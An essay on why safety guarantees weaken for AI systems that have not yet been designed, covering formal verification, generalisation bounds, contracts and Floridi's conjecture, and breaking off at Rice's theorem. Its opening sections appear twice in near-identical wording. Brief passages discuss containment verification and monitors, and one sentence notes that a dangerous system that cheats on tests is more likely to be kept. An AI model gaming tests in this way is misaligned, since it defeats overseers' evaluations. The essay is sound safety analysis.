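# Safety guarantees for AI systems that have not been built yet

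## What a safety guarantee states

A safety guarantee is a claim that a described system meets a specification as long as certain listed assumptions hold. Whoever makes the claim either proves it or attaches a probability to it. Engineers have long worked with such claims. Chip designers routinely prove properties of their circuits, and aircraft and nuclear power plants have to pass strict safety certification. The idea is newer and much less settled in AI. Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems more capable than any that exist today, and they want them before anyone builds those systems, because a dangerous system might do harm before tests reveal the danger. But a guarantee depends on a description of the system, and unlike chip designers, these researchers have very little to describe because nobody has designed the system yet.

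### The parts of a guarantee

Formal methods is the field of mathematical proofs about computer systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its usual procedure. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and a program called a verifier outputs "yes" or "no". A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. With a "yes", some verifiers also give a proof that others can inspect. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, explains that specifying the environment separately makes the assumptions about it explicit.

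Five parts make up a guarantee in this sense. The system description, S, contains the facts about the system's design that a proof or calculation may use. The world model, W, is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions change it. The specification, Φ, is an exact statement of which behaviours or outcomes count as acceptable. The assumptions, A, cover whatever else has to be true, such as the state in which the system starts. The conclusion then takes one of two forms:

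A ⇒ (S, acting in W, always satisfies Φ)

A ⇒ Pr(S, acting in W, violates Φ) ≤ ε

A safety guarantee states that, if its assumptions hold, the system as described will never break the specification in the world as modelled, or will break it with probability at most ε.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give a version of the safety guarantee for AI systems that act over time. They represent the system as a policy, a function that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Their specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. They treat a full proof as the case in which the probability of failure under the world model is zero.

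### A train that has to stop

Suppose a train travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its brakes slow it by at least 3 m/s². If they slow it by exactly 3 m/s², it stops in 10 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 15 m/s, so it covers 150 m. In general, a train with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in time v/a and distance v²/(2a). Stronger braking shortens the distance, so the train stops within 150 m.

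Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page by the makers of the theorem prover KeYmaera, contains the same fact as a proved formula about the European Train Control System, a standard under which each train receives a limit on how far it may go:

v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m

Here z is the train's position, b its braking power and m the end of the track it may use. The arrow means "if … then". The square brackets mean that the statement after them is true in every state that a run of the system can lead to (Platzer and Quesel, 2009, *European Train Control System*). With v = 30 and b = 3, the condition on the left becomes m − z ≥ 150, so the train must have at least 150 m of permitted track ahead of it.

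| Part | In the train example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System description | The brakes give at least 3 m/s² | Whether worn brakes still do |
| World model | Deceleration a stops a train within v²/2a | Slopes, curves and wind |
| Assumptions | The speed is 30 m/s, the brakes act at once and the wheels grip the rail | How long a driver or computer takes to react (one second costs another 30 m) |
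| Specification | The train stays on its permitted track | Whether passengers fall over; what comes up from behind |
| Conclusion | The train stops within 150 m in every run | A train at 40 m/s, which needs 267 m |

The brakes in this example are better than real ones. According to RAIB (2007), the British rail accident investigator, the strongest setting on many modern trains gives at least 1.2 m/s². At 1.2 m/s², the train needs 375 m to stop instead of 150 m. Sustaining even that rate requires a coefficient of friction between wheel and rail of at least 0.12. Dry rail typically offers 0.20 or more, but wet rail can drop to 0.10. In severe conditions the coefficient falls below 0.03, which is too low even for 0.3 m/s², a rate at which the train would need 1,500 m to stop. The figure for the brakes is therefore partly an assumption about the track.

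That assumption sometimes fails. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) traces a crash in October 2024 to a train that ran past its authorised stopping position. Low grip was one of three factors, though the grip was not exceptionally low for that stretch of line in October.

Engineers can respond by adding more of the world to the model. Later proofs on the Symbolaris page include slope, curvature, resistance and the time air pressure takes to travel along the brakes. Platzer and Quesel also found that the official specification of the train control system left out conditions on speed, distance and braking that are needed to prevent collisions. They had to work these out themselves before they could complete the proof.

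A proof can also succeed because the model excludes the controller's failures. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a vehicle controller that has to stop before an obstacle. The model discards every run in which the obstacle is closer than the shortest possible braking distance, since no controller could stop in time from there. The discarded runs include those in which the controller's own weak braking brought the vehicle that close, so the verifier accepts the formula even though the controller is unsafe.

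### What each kind of guarantee needs to know

Different safety guarantees require different knowledge about the system. The main kinds appear in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop.

A worst-case proof covers every run that the model allows, however unlikely. The workshop's examples include local robustness, which means that a neural network's output stays the same when its input changes by a small, bounded amount. They also include ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Verifiers can check these networks' outputs for given ranges of inputs. A worst-case proof requires every fact that the property depends on. For the train, this was little more than one number, a lower limit on braking. For a neural network, it is usually hard to know in advance which weights (the internal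 numbers that training adjusts) matter, so the verifier has to work from all of them. The workshop participants therefore named scale as a main obstacle, along with the need to make assumptions about the environment.

A probabilistic bound requires less knowledge of each component, but it depends on probabilities and on knowing how they combine. Dalrymple and colleagues take two redundant components that each fail at most once in n uses. If the failures are independent, the components fail together at most once in n² uses, or once in a million when n = 1,000. But if the same fog blinds both of a car's sensors, the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand. The workshop participants also worried that the assumed distribution of inputs may not match the real one and that the bounds can miss rare events.

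Uncertainty about the world model also turns a proof into a probabilistic bound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps.

A statistical test requires the finished system, but no knowledge of how it works inside. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. I would read that "probably" loosely.

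## What a safety guarantee states

A safety guarantee is a claim, either proved or given a probability, that a described system meets a specification as long as certain listed assumptions hold. Engineers have long worked with such claims. Chip designers routinely prove properties of their circuits, and aircraft and nuclear power plants have to pass strict safety certification. For artificial intelligence, the idea is newer and much less settled. Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems more capable than any that exist today before anyone builds them, because a dangerous system might cause harm before tests reveal the danger. But a guarantee has to describe the system it covers, and unlike chip designers, these researchers have very little to describe because nobody has designed the system yet.

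### The parts of a guarantee

Formal methods is the field of mathematical proofs about computer systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its usual procedure. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and a program called the verifier outputs "yes" or "no". A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. Some verifiers also support a "yes" with a proof that others can inspect. *Trustworthy AI* (Jeannette Wing, 2020) says the environment is specified separately to make the assumptions about it explicit.

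Five parts make up a guarantee in this sense. The system description, S, contains the facts about the system's design that a proof or calculation may use. The world model, W, is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions change it. The specification, Φ, is an exact statement of which behaviours or outcomes count as acceptable. The assumptions, A, cover whatever else has to be true, such as the state in which the system starts. The conclusion then takes one of two forms:

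A ⇒ (S, acting in W, always satisfies Φ)

A ⇒ Pr(S, acting in W, violates Φ) ≤ ε

A safety guarantee states that, if its assumptions hold, the system as described will never break the specification in the world as modelled, or will break it with probability at most ε.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the guarantee for AI systems that act over time. It represents the system as a policy, a function that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The paper treats a full proof as the case where the probability of failure, relative to the world model, is zero.

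### A train that has to stop

Suppose a train travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its brakes slow it by at least 3 m/s². At exactly 3 m/s², it stops in 10 seconds. Its average speed in that time is 15 m/s, so it covers 150 m. In general, a train with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in time v/a and distance v²/(2a). Stronger braking shortens the distance, so the train is guaranteed to stop within 150 m.

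Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page by the makers of the theorem prover KeYmaera, contains the same fact as a proved formula about the European Train Control System, a standard under which each train receives a limit on how far it may go:

v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m

Here z is the train's position, b its braking power and m the end of the track it may use. The arrow means "if … then". As Platzer and Quesel (2009) explain in *European Train Control System*, whatever follows the square brackets must be true in every state that a run of the system leads to. With v = 30 and b = 3, the condition on the left becomes m − z ≥ 150, so the train must have at least 150 metres of permitted track ahead of it.

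| Part | In the train example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System description | The brakes give at least 3 m/s² | Whether worn brakes still do |
| World model | A train with deceleration a stops within v²/2a | Slopes, curves and wind |
| Assumptions | The speed is 30 m/s, the brakes act at once and the wheels grip the rail | How long a driver or computer takes to react (one second costs another 30 m) |
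| Specification | The train stays on its permitted track | Whether passengers fall over; what comes up from behind |
| Conclusion | The train stops within 150 m in every run | A train at 40 m/s, which needs 267 m |

The brakes in this example are stronger than real ones. According to RAIB (2007), the British rail accident investigator, the strongest setting on many modern trains gives a deceleration of at least 1.2 m/s². At that rate, the stopping distance increases from 150 m to 375 m. Sustaining even 1.2 m/s² requires a coefficient of friction between wheel and rail of at least 0.12. The coefficient is typically 0.20 or more on dry rail, but it can drop to 0.10 on wet rail. In severe conditions it falls below 0.03, which is too low even for a deceleration of 0.3 m/s², at which the train would need 1,500 m to stop. The figure for the brakes is therefore partly an assumption about the track.

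That assumption sometimes fails. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) traces an October 2024 crash to a train that ran past its authorised stopping position. Low grip was one of three factors, though the grip was not exceptionally low for that area in October.

Engineers can respond by adding more physical detail to the model. Later proofs on the Symbolaris page include slope, curvature, resistance and the time air pressure takes to travel along the brakes. Platzer and Quesel also found that the official specification of the train control system left out conditions needed to prevent collisions, such as how early a train must start braking. They had to work these out themselves.

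A proof can also succeed for an unsafe controller if the model excludes the controller's failures. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a vehicle controller that has to stop before an obstacle. The model discards every run in which the obstacle is closer than the shortest possible braking distance. No controller could stop in time from there, but in some of these runs the controller itself let the vehicle get that close, and the proof doesn't count those failures.

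### What each kind of guarantee needs to know

Different safety guarantees require different knowledge about the system. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the main kinds of guarantee.

A worst-case proof covers every run that the model allows, however unlikely. One example from the workshop is local robustness, which means that a neural network's output stays the same when its input changes by a small, bounded amount. Another is ACAS Xu, a family of networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft, for which verifiers can check how the outputs relate to the inputs. Such a proof requires every fact on which the property depends. For the train, this was little more than a lower limit on braking. For a neural network, we usually can't tell in advance which weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts)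 matter, so the verifier has to work from all of them. The workshop participants named scale as a main obstacle, along with the need to make assumptions about the environment.

A probabilistic bound requires less knowledge of each component, but it requires probabilities and an understanding of how they combine. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two redundant components that each fail at most once in n uses. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at most once in n² uses, which is one in a million when n is 1,000. But if the same fog blinds both of a car's sensors, the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand. The workshop participants were similarly concerned that these bounds assume a distribution of inputs that may not match the real one, and that they can miss rare events.

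A proof also gives only a probabilistic bound if the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a specification proven for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps.

A statistical test requires no knowledge of how a system works internally, but it does require running the system, so it can't be used on one that hasn't been built. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. The evidence is weaker than "probably" suggests. If failures are independent, a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass this test 37% of the time, and at 95% confidence the test only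 supports a limit of about three failures per million miles. That limit also applies only while conditions stay the same, and they could change if, for example, human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

A safety case lays out the evidence about a system and the reasoning that leads from it to the conclusion that people can safely use the system for a given purpose. It can combine proofs, bounds and tests with facts about staff and procedures, so the knowledge needed depends on the particular argument.

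Operators can also check some assumptions while a system is running. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently. For example, a train might measure its grip and slow down when the rail is slippery. But the workshop participants pointed out that a monitor often has no access to the truth it should check against.

### What formal methods can assure about AI now

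A safety guarantee for a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, can state something about the system's surroundings but very little about its behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It names the code that AI systems write, the software around a model and the measures that contain it as candidates for proof. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise proposes to verify that an AI agent can act only within approved systems, that access controls hold and that sensitive processes stay isolated, and it suggests that AI-written code could make such verification practical at scale. Its claim that these properties would then hold "under all possible conditions" goes too far, because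 a proof covers only the conditions in its formal model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses of the hardware. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) is more careful and acknowledges that a proof depends in part on the match between the formal model and the deployed system. An engineer may thus be able to prove that an AI agent cannot open a certain file, but not that it will write nothing harmful in the files it is allowed to open.

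### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A probabilistic bound needs a value for ε, and whether anyone can supply one depends on what people know about the situation.

Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets gives each number a chance of 1 in 37.

Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, engineers opening a railway line through a wood know that fallen leaves may make the rails slippery, but nobody has records of how often this happens there. Economists often call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921.

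Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. For example, experts disagree about which effects AI systems that outperform people at most work could have on governments over the next fifty years, as well as how likely each effect is.

A worst-case proof can handle uncertainty without using probabilities. The engineer lists everything the environment might do and proves that the system meets the specification in every case. Seshia and colleagues explain that such lists usually include more behaviour than is possible, which is harmless for a proof as long as the system still meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for this kind of uncertainty in their definition. Their world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the set can contain many distributions when nobody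 knows which is right.

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can list everything a system's environment might do. This can be true even for a system that already exists. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could define all the relevant variables for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, let alone all the behaviour. Making the list very broad does not help much, because the verifier then reports many failures that could never occur on a real road.

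### Unbuilt but designed, and undesigned

A safety guarantee can be given for a system that does not exist yet. The drawings for an unbuilt nuclear reactor specify its fuel, coolant and dimensions, and physicists know a good deal about how heat and neutrons behave in such an arrangement. Engineers can therefore calculate what would happen after a pump failure before construction begins. Platzer and Quesel likewise published their proofs when the most advanced level of the European Train Control System had not yet been installed.

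Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence that such theory is valuable. They report that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as civil engineers understood structures better. Better materials and inspection presumably contributed too, but an engineer who can calculate loads from a drawing can reject an unsafe design before the bridge is built.

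A future AI system of unknown architecture has been neither designed nor built. Architecture here means a system's components, how they are connected and how they are trained. Seshia and colleagues observe that in most traditional uses of formal verification, the engineer knows the system precisely, as a computer program or a circuit description. No such description exists for the future AI system. Its world model is also harder to specify, because what a system can do to its environment depends on what the system is. A neural network that has an architecture but has not yet been trained is an intermediate case, because engineers know its components and connections but not the weights that will determine its behaviour.

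The proof of the train formula leaves the braking power, b, unspecified. The formula holds whatever value b turns out to have, so the engineer can fill in the number once the train is built. But it still depends on there being a train on a track, with brakes. For an AI system that nobody has designed, it is not yet clear which variables a formula should contain.

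## Why a guarantee weakens when the system is not yet specified

Five premises explain why a guarantee gets weaker when nobody has designed the system yet:

1. A safety guarantee is about a described system.
2. Its proof uses particular facts from the description.
3. Before anyone designs the system, people can describe only a class of systems to which it will belong.
4. A guarantee that covers a whole class (a class guarantee) is as weak as the worst member makes it.
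5. A narrower class allows a more precise guarantee, but the real system is then likelier to fall outside the class.

Anyone who wants a guarantee before the design exists therefore has to trade precision against coverage.

Suppose a railway orders a train that the manufacturer has not begun to design. The engineers know only that the brakes will slow it by somewhere between 1 and 8 m/s². From 30 m/s, the train will stop in a distance between 56 m and 450 m, and a guarantee for the whole class has to use the 450 m. The engineers can shorten the distance by assuming better brakes. In this table, the percentages are made-up degrees of confidence:

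| Assumed braking | Guaranteed stopping distance | Chance that the train fits the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 m/s² | 450 m | 100% |
| At least 2 m/s² | 225 m | 80% |
| At least 3 m/s² | 150 m | 50% |

Narrowing the class does not always weaken the guarantee. If the law requires brakes of at least 3 m/s² and the manufacturer obeys it, all three chances are 100%. But this requires a reason to believe that the system will fall within the narrower class, and there are few such reasons for future AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known ways of failing, and argues that today's generative AI lacks all three, even though engineers can at least inspect it.

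### Missing numbers, undefined terms and assumptions nobody can check

For the train's brakes, the engineers have the right formula but lack one value, so they use a range and narrow it as the design proceeds. For an AI system, the range can be very wide. If each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and the system takes between a thousand and ten million actions a day, the upper limit on expected failures is anywhere from about one every three years to ten a day.

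An undefined term is harder to repair because there is no formula yet. For example, suppose the specification is "the system never harms a patient" and the system is an AI adviser that recommends an operation. The operation kills 1 in 100 patients, but 10 in 100 would die without it. The adviser breaks the specification about once in every 100 patients if "harm" means a death that results from following the advice, but meets it if "harm" means leaving patients worse off on average than they would have been without the advice.

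The word "agent" causes similar trouble. Suppose a rule allows each agent to spend £100 a day, and the system turns out to consist of 1,000 copies of one model that exchange messages. The system's daily limit is £100 if the copies count as one agent and £100,000 if they count as 1,000. People who write the rule before the design exists may not realise they need to say how to count copies.

Other assumptions are clear, but nobody can check them yet. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives limits on the error rates of judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. These limits assume that the other model's weights and instructions, and the mix of prompts it receives, stay the same after certification. If any of these change, someone has to compute new limits. The operator of an existing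 system can compare the weights with a stored copy and look at a sample of the prompts, but neither is possible for a model that has not been built.

### How a large class makes a bound useless

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new examples than on its training examples. It gives a numerical measure of how a guarantee weakens when it has to cover a large class of models.

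Let H be a class of hypotheses, each a complete predictor, such as a neural network with every weight set to a particular value. Suppose we measure each hypothesis's error rate on n examples, drawn independently from the same source as the examples it will be used on later. For a single hypothesis chosen before the measurement, the chance that the true error rate is more than t above the measured one is at most e^(−2nt²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.

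But training picks a hypothesis after seeing the examples, and it may pick one that did well by luck. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the theorem therefore has to control many hypotheses at once. If |H| is the number of hypotheses, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading measurement is at most |H| × e^(−2nt²). Call the acceptable chance of failure δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

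t = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis in the class has a true error rate more than t above its measured one. The table uses a million examples (n = 10⁶) and a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01):

| What training could produce | Bits needed to pick out one hypothesis | Bound t |
|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen before anyone saw the examples | 0 | 0.0015 |
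| Any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| Anything that fits in one megabyte | 8 million | 1.7 |
| Any model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each | 16 trillion | about 2,400 |

A bound of 0.019 is useful because it means the true error rate is at most 1.9 percentage points above the measured one. A bound of 2,400 is true but vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines a vacuous bound as one higher than the largest possible loss. With a million examples, t falls below 1 only if the whole class fits in about 2.9 million bits, or 360 kilobytes. The trillion-parameter model would need more than 5.5 trillion independent examples to get t below 1.

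In the last row, engineers know how many parameters the model has and how precisely it stores them, but not knowing their values is enough to make the bound useless. For an AI system of unknown architecture, nobody can even calculate |H|.

The bound is so weak because the class contains terrible predictors. Neural networks can learn training examples with completely random labels, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* notes, so some settings of the weights purely memorise. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, explain that among the settings of a single network that fit the training data, some get new examples wrong and others get them right. Training tends to find good settings in practice, but a proof about the whole class can't use that tendency.

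### Bounds for language models that already exist

Researchers can use compression to get a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the class. They assign each hypothesis h a probability P(h) before they see the examples, then replace ln|H| in the formula with ln(1/P(h)). If all hypotheses get the same probability, this is the old formula. If hypotheses with shorter descriptions get higher probabilities, the penalty depends on how far the trained model can be compressed. A model that compresses to C bits has a penalty of about C × ln 2, plus a small correction, no matter how many other models the class contains. If a trillion-parameter model compressed to 1,000 bits, its bound would again be about 0.019.

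Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this idea to compute what they call the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. They trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in a way that forced the trained model to have a short description. The best bound on these models' error rate in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way got a bound of 100%. But the compression that improved the bound also made the models' text worse, and it was often ungrammatical.

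Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then obtained much better bounds in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They treated each token, rather than each document, as an example, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples. They used published LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits and did not change how the models had been trained. The error bound was 47.50% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 58.26% for the one with 70 billion. By a rough calculation, the larger model did worse because its weights take up about 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to its measured error rate, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

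Theory can give non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but these bounds don't help with a model that nobody has trained, because the calculation needs the model's measured error rate and compressed size. The 2024 bounds cover new tokens that follow passages from the data used in the calculation, but they don't extend to new passages. A bound on next-token errors also doesn't limit how often a model gives dangerous advice.

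Someone who has the finished model can usually do better by testing it on examples kept out of training. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best theoretical bounds for neural networks as much weaker than the estimates from such tests. The tests have this advantage because, as the first row of the table shows, there is no penalty for the size of a model's class when the model is chosen before the test examples.

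Models that have a design but no weights yet are a partial exception. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a model's average training loss and the expected loss of a compressed version of it. In the paper's worked example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per compressed weight has a gap of at most about 1.8 nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Its training loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give about 11.

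About 1.7 of those 1.8 nats depend only on the vocabulary, the bits per weight and the ratio of tokens to parameters, all of which a developer can settle before training. The other 0.1 and the training loss can be measured only once the model is trained. Finzi and colleagues also measured how these remaining terms change across models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and they predict tighter bounds for larger models if the training data grows in proportion. Their prediction extrapolates from a trend and covers only models built and trained the same way.

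### Contracts between components

Engineers often work without particular facts about a component by using a contract that states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return. For example, a railway can require brakes from any supplier to slow the train by at least 3 m/s². Engineers can then prove that the train stops within 150 m without knowing anything else about how the brakes work. This is a serious objection to the premise that a proof uses particular facts from the system's description.

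Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, envisages a similar division of labour for a self-driving car, with a verified braking controller beside a neural network that interprets camera images. If the controller's proof assumes that the network never reports an obstacle as further away than it is, engineers could finish the proof before training the network. But someone would still have to show separately that the network satisfies this assumption, and for that they need its weights or a test of the finished network.

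A contract can also place no requirements on the AI system. *Containment Verification* (2026) represents the AI as an empty piece of code that may return any action, so the proof covers only what the surrounding software lets through. Another proposal is to verify each of an AI system's outputs but not the system itself.

Combining components brings back some of the difficulty. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a dangerous program, and that agents proved safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, suppose one agent can read medical records but cannot send messages, while another can send messages but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if the first can pass records to the second, together they can leak all of them. A contract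 that rules this out has to cover what passes between the agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which favours contracts for AI agents, concedes that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

A guarantee can sometimes be proved before the AI system is specified, because the interface supplies every fact the proof needs, as with limits on which files an AI agent can open. But a contract requiring the system to give no harmful medical advice would only restate what has to be proved.

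### Designs chosen to suit the proof

Developers decide what to build, so they can commit to specific properties of a system before designing it, instead of describing only a class of systems. For example, a developer could announce that everything a model learns in its last stage of training will fit in 1,000 bits. With a million suitable examples, the bound of 0.019 would then apply before that stage began.

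Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come close to doing this. They study training in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running the code it wrote. They first train a strong "teacher" model without regard to its size, then train a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and finally round those numbers. On average, what the student learned was 14,796 times more compressible than what the teacher learned, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

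Small design choices can change the bound a lot. Lamb and colleagues used one scaling number for all of a judge's layers instead of one per layer. In their smallest setting for a 32-layer model, this cut the description of what the judge had learned from 576 bits to 80. By the formula above, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound falls from about 14 percentage points to about 6. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by counting only an adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the rest stay fixed.

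All these results start from a finished base model, whose size doesn't count towards the bound. They show that developers can design the last, small step of training to suit a proof. Doing the same for the base model is much harder. When Lotfi and colleagues imposed a similar restriction from the start of training, their GPT-2 models produced ungrammatical text.

The objection also helps only with developers who accept the restriction. A developer who expects to lose between 3% and 16% of a model's accuracy may well refuse, and then its system falls outside the class. Refusal could become rarer if AI coding agents make proofs easier to produce, as *AI Security Priorities* suggests. Still, a guarantee about systems built in one way covers future AI only if people build it that way.

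### Worst cases and typical cases

A class guarantee can also be much too pessimistic. If nearly all trains in a class stop within 150 m, a planner may care more about that than about the one train that needs 450 m. This objection is stronger for neural networks, because the class contains vast numbers of useless predictors that training almost never produces. Compression bounds work partly because they are tighter for simple hypotheses, and training often finds models that compress well.

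A claim about typical systems depends on how likely each system in the class is. For a known architecture and training procedure, researchers can train many models and count how many go wrong. For an AI system that nobody has designed, they would need probabilities for what future developers will build, and experts disagree on those.

Even a low average risk may not be reassuring when there are many systems. If one system in 1,000 is dangerous and developers deploy 1,000 systems, each drawn independently, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63%. In practice, developers keep the systems with the best test results rather than drawing at random, so a dangerous system that does well by cheating on the tests is more likely than average to be kept.

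The worst-member premise is still correct for guarantees that cover every member, because it follows from the meaning of "every". The objection gives a reason to want a claim that holds for most members instead. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage a single bad system could do. Typical behaviour is probably what matters for a spam filter, but it is a poor basis for approving a system that could cause a catastrophe on its own.

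### Floridi's conjecture on certainty and scope

Floridi, a philosopher, proposes a general law that resembles the trade between precision and coverage. His conjecture is that an AI system cannot have both a broad range of tasks and a guarantee of being right. He defines two quantities for an AI system M:

C(M) = 1 − (the highest probability of error on any input)

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

C(M) is the system's certainty. It equals 1 if the system gives the correct answer to every input. S(M) is its scope, where I is the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the set. The conjecture states that there is a constant k, greater than 0 and less than 1 and the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies:

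C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

If Floridi's conjecture is true, a system with perfect certainty has a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope makes errors that no engineering can remove. Floridi supports the conjecture with known limits on verification and learning but offers no proof. He suspects it will remain an empirical regularity, neither proved nor refuted.

In July 2025, Generoso Immediato argued in *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025) that nobody could prove or disprove the conjecture, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. By December he had a disproof, which he presented in *No Universal Hyperbola* (2025). The proof doesn't require the exact complexity, only that it exceeds some value.

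One half of the disproof uses the version of Kolmogorov complexity in which no valid program may be the beginning of another. Every program then has at least one bit, so every scope is at least 2. Since k is less than 1, certainty must be below one half, and every system covered by the conjecture would have some input on which it is wrong more than half the time. The other half drops this restriction on programs. Immediato chooses a finite set of outputs that takes a very long program to describe, and a system that gives the right output for every input, so its certainty is 1 and its scope exceeds k. This argument works however large k is, because the set of outputs can be arbitrarily complex.

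Floridi never formally defines "sufficiently expressive", so he could answer Immediato by defining it to exclude Immediato's systems. Immediato replies that this would also exclude the simple, provable systems that the conjecture was meant to cover.

The two quantities also don't measure what Floridi wants them to. The set of all possible texts of up to 100,000 characters has a very low complexity, because a program of a few lines can list them, but a system that answers them all has an enormous range. A list of a thousand random 20-digit numbers has a far higher complexity, though it covers far fewer inputs. And C(M) depends on how often the system is wrong, so a system that is always right has a certainty of 1 even if no one can guarantee that it is always right.

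The conjecture therefore adds little to the five premises, which already imply, without a universal constant, that a guarantee gets weaker as it covers more. A correct version of Floridi's law would add something important, because it would limit even a system whose every detail engineers know. The premises, by contrast, describe a lack of information, some of which a finished design can supply.

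## Proofs that cover every possible system

Some theorems hold for any architecture, so they apply even to systems that have not been designed yet. Those from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, are negative and show that no checker can judge every program correctly. Cryptography has positive theorems, which show that a message stays secret from every attacker with limited information or computing power, even one using a machine that nobody has built yet.

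### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm always stops and gives the right answer. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose an algorithm D could correctly predict, for every program, whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. Someone could then write a program G that reads any program's code and runs D on it. G stops if D predicts that the program runs forever, and runs forever if D predicts that it stops. When G receives its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong and no such algorithm exists.

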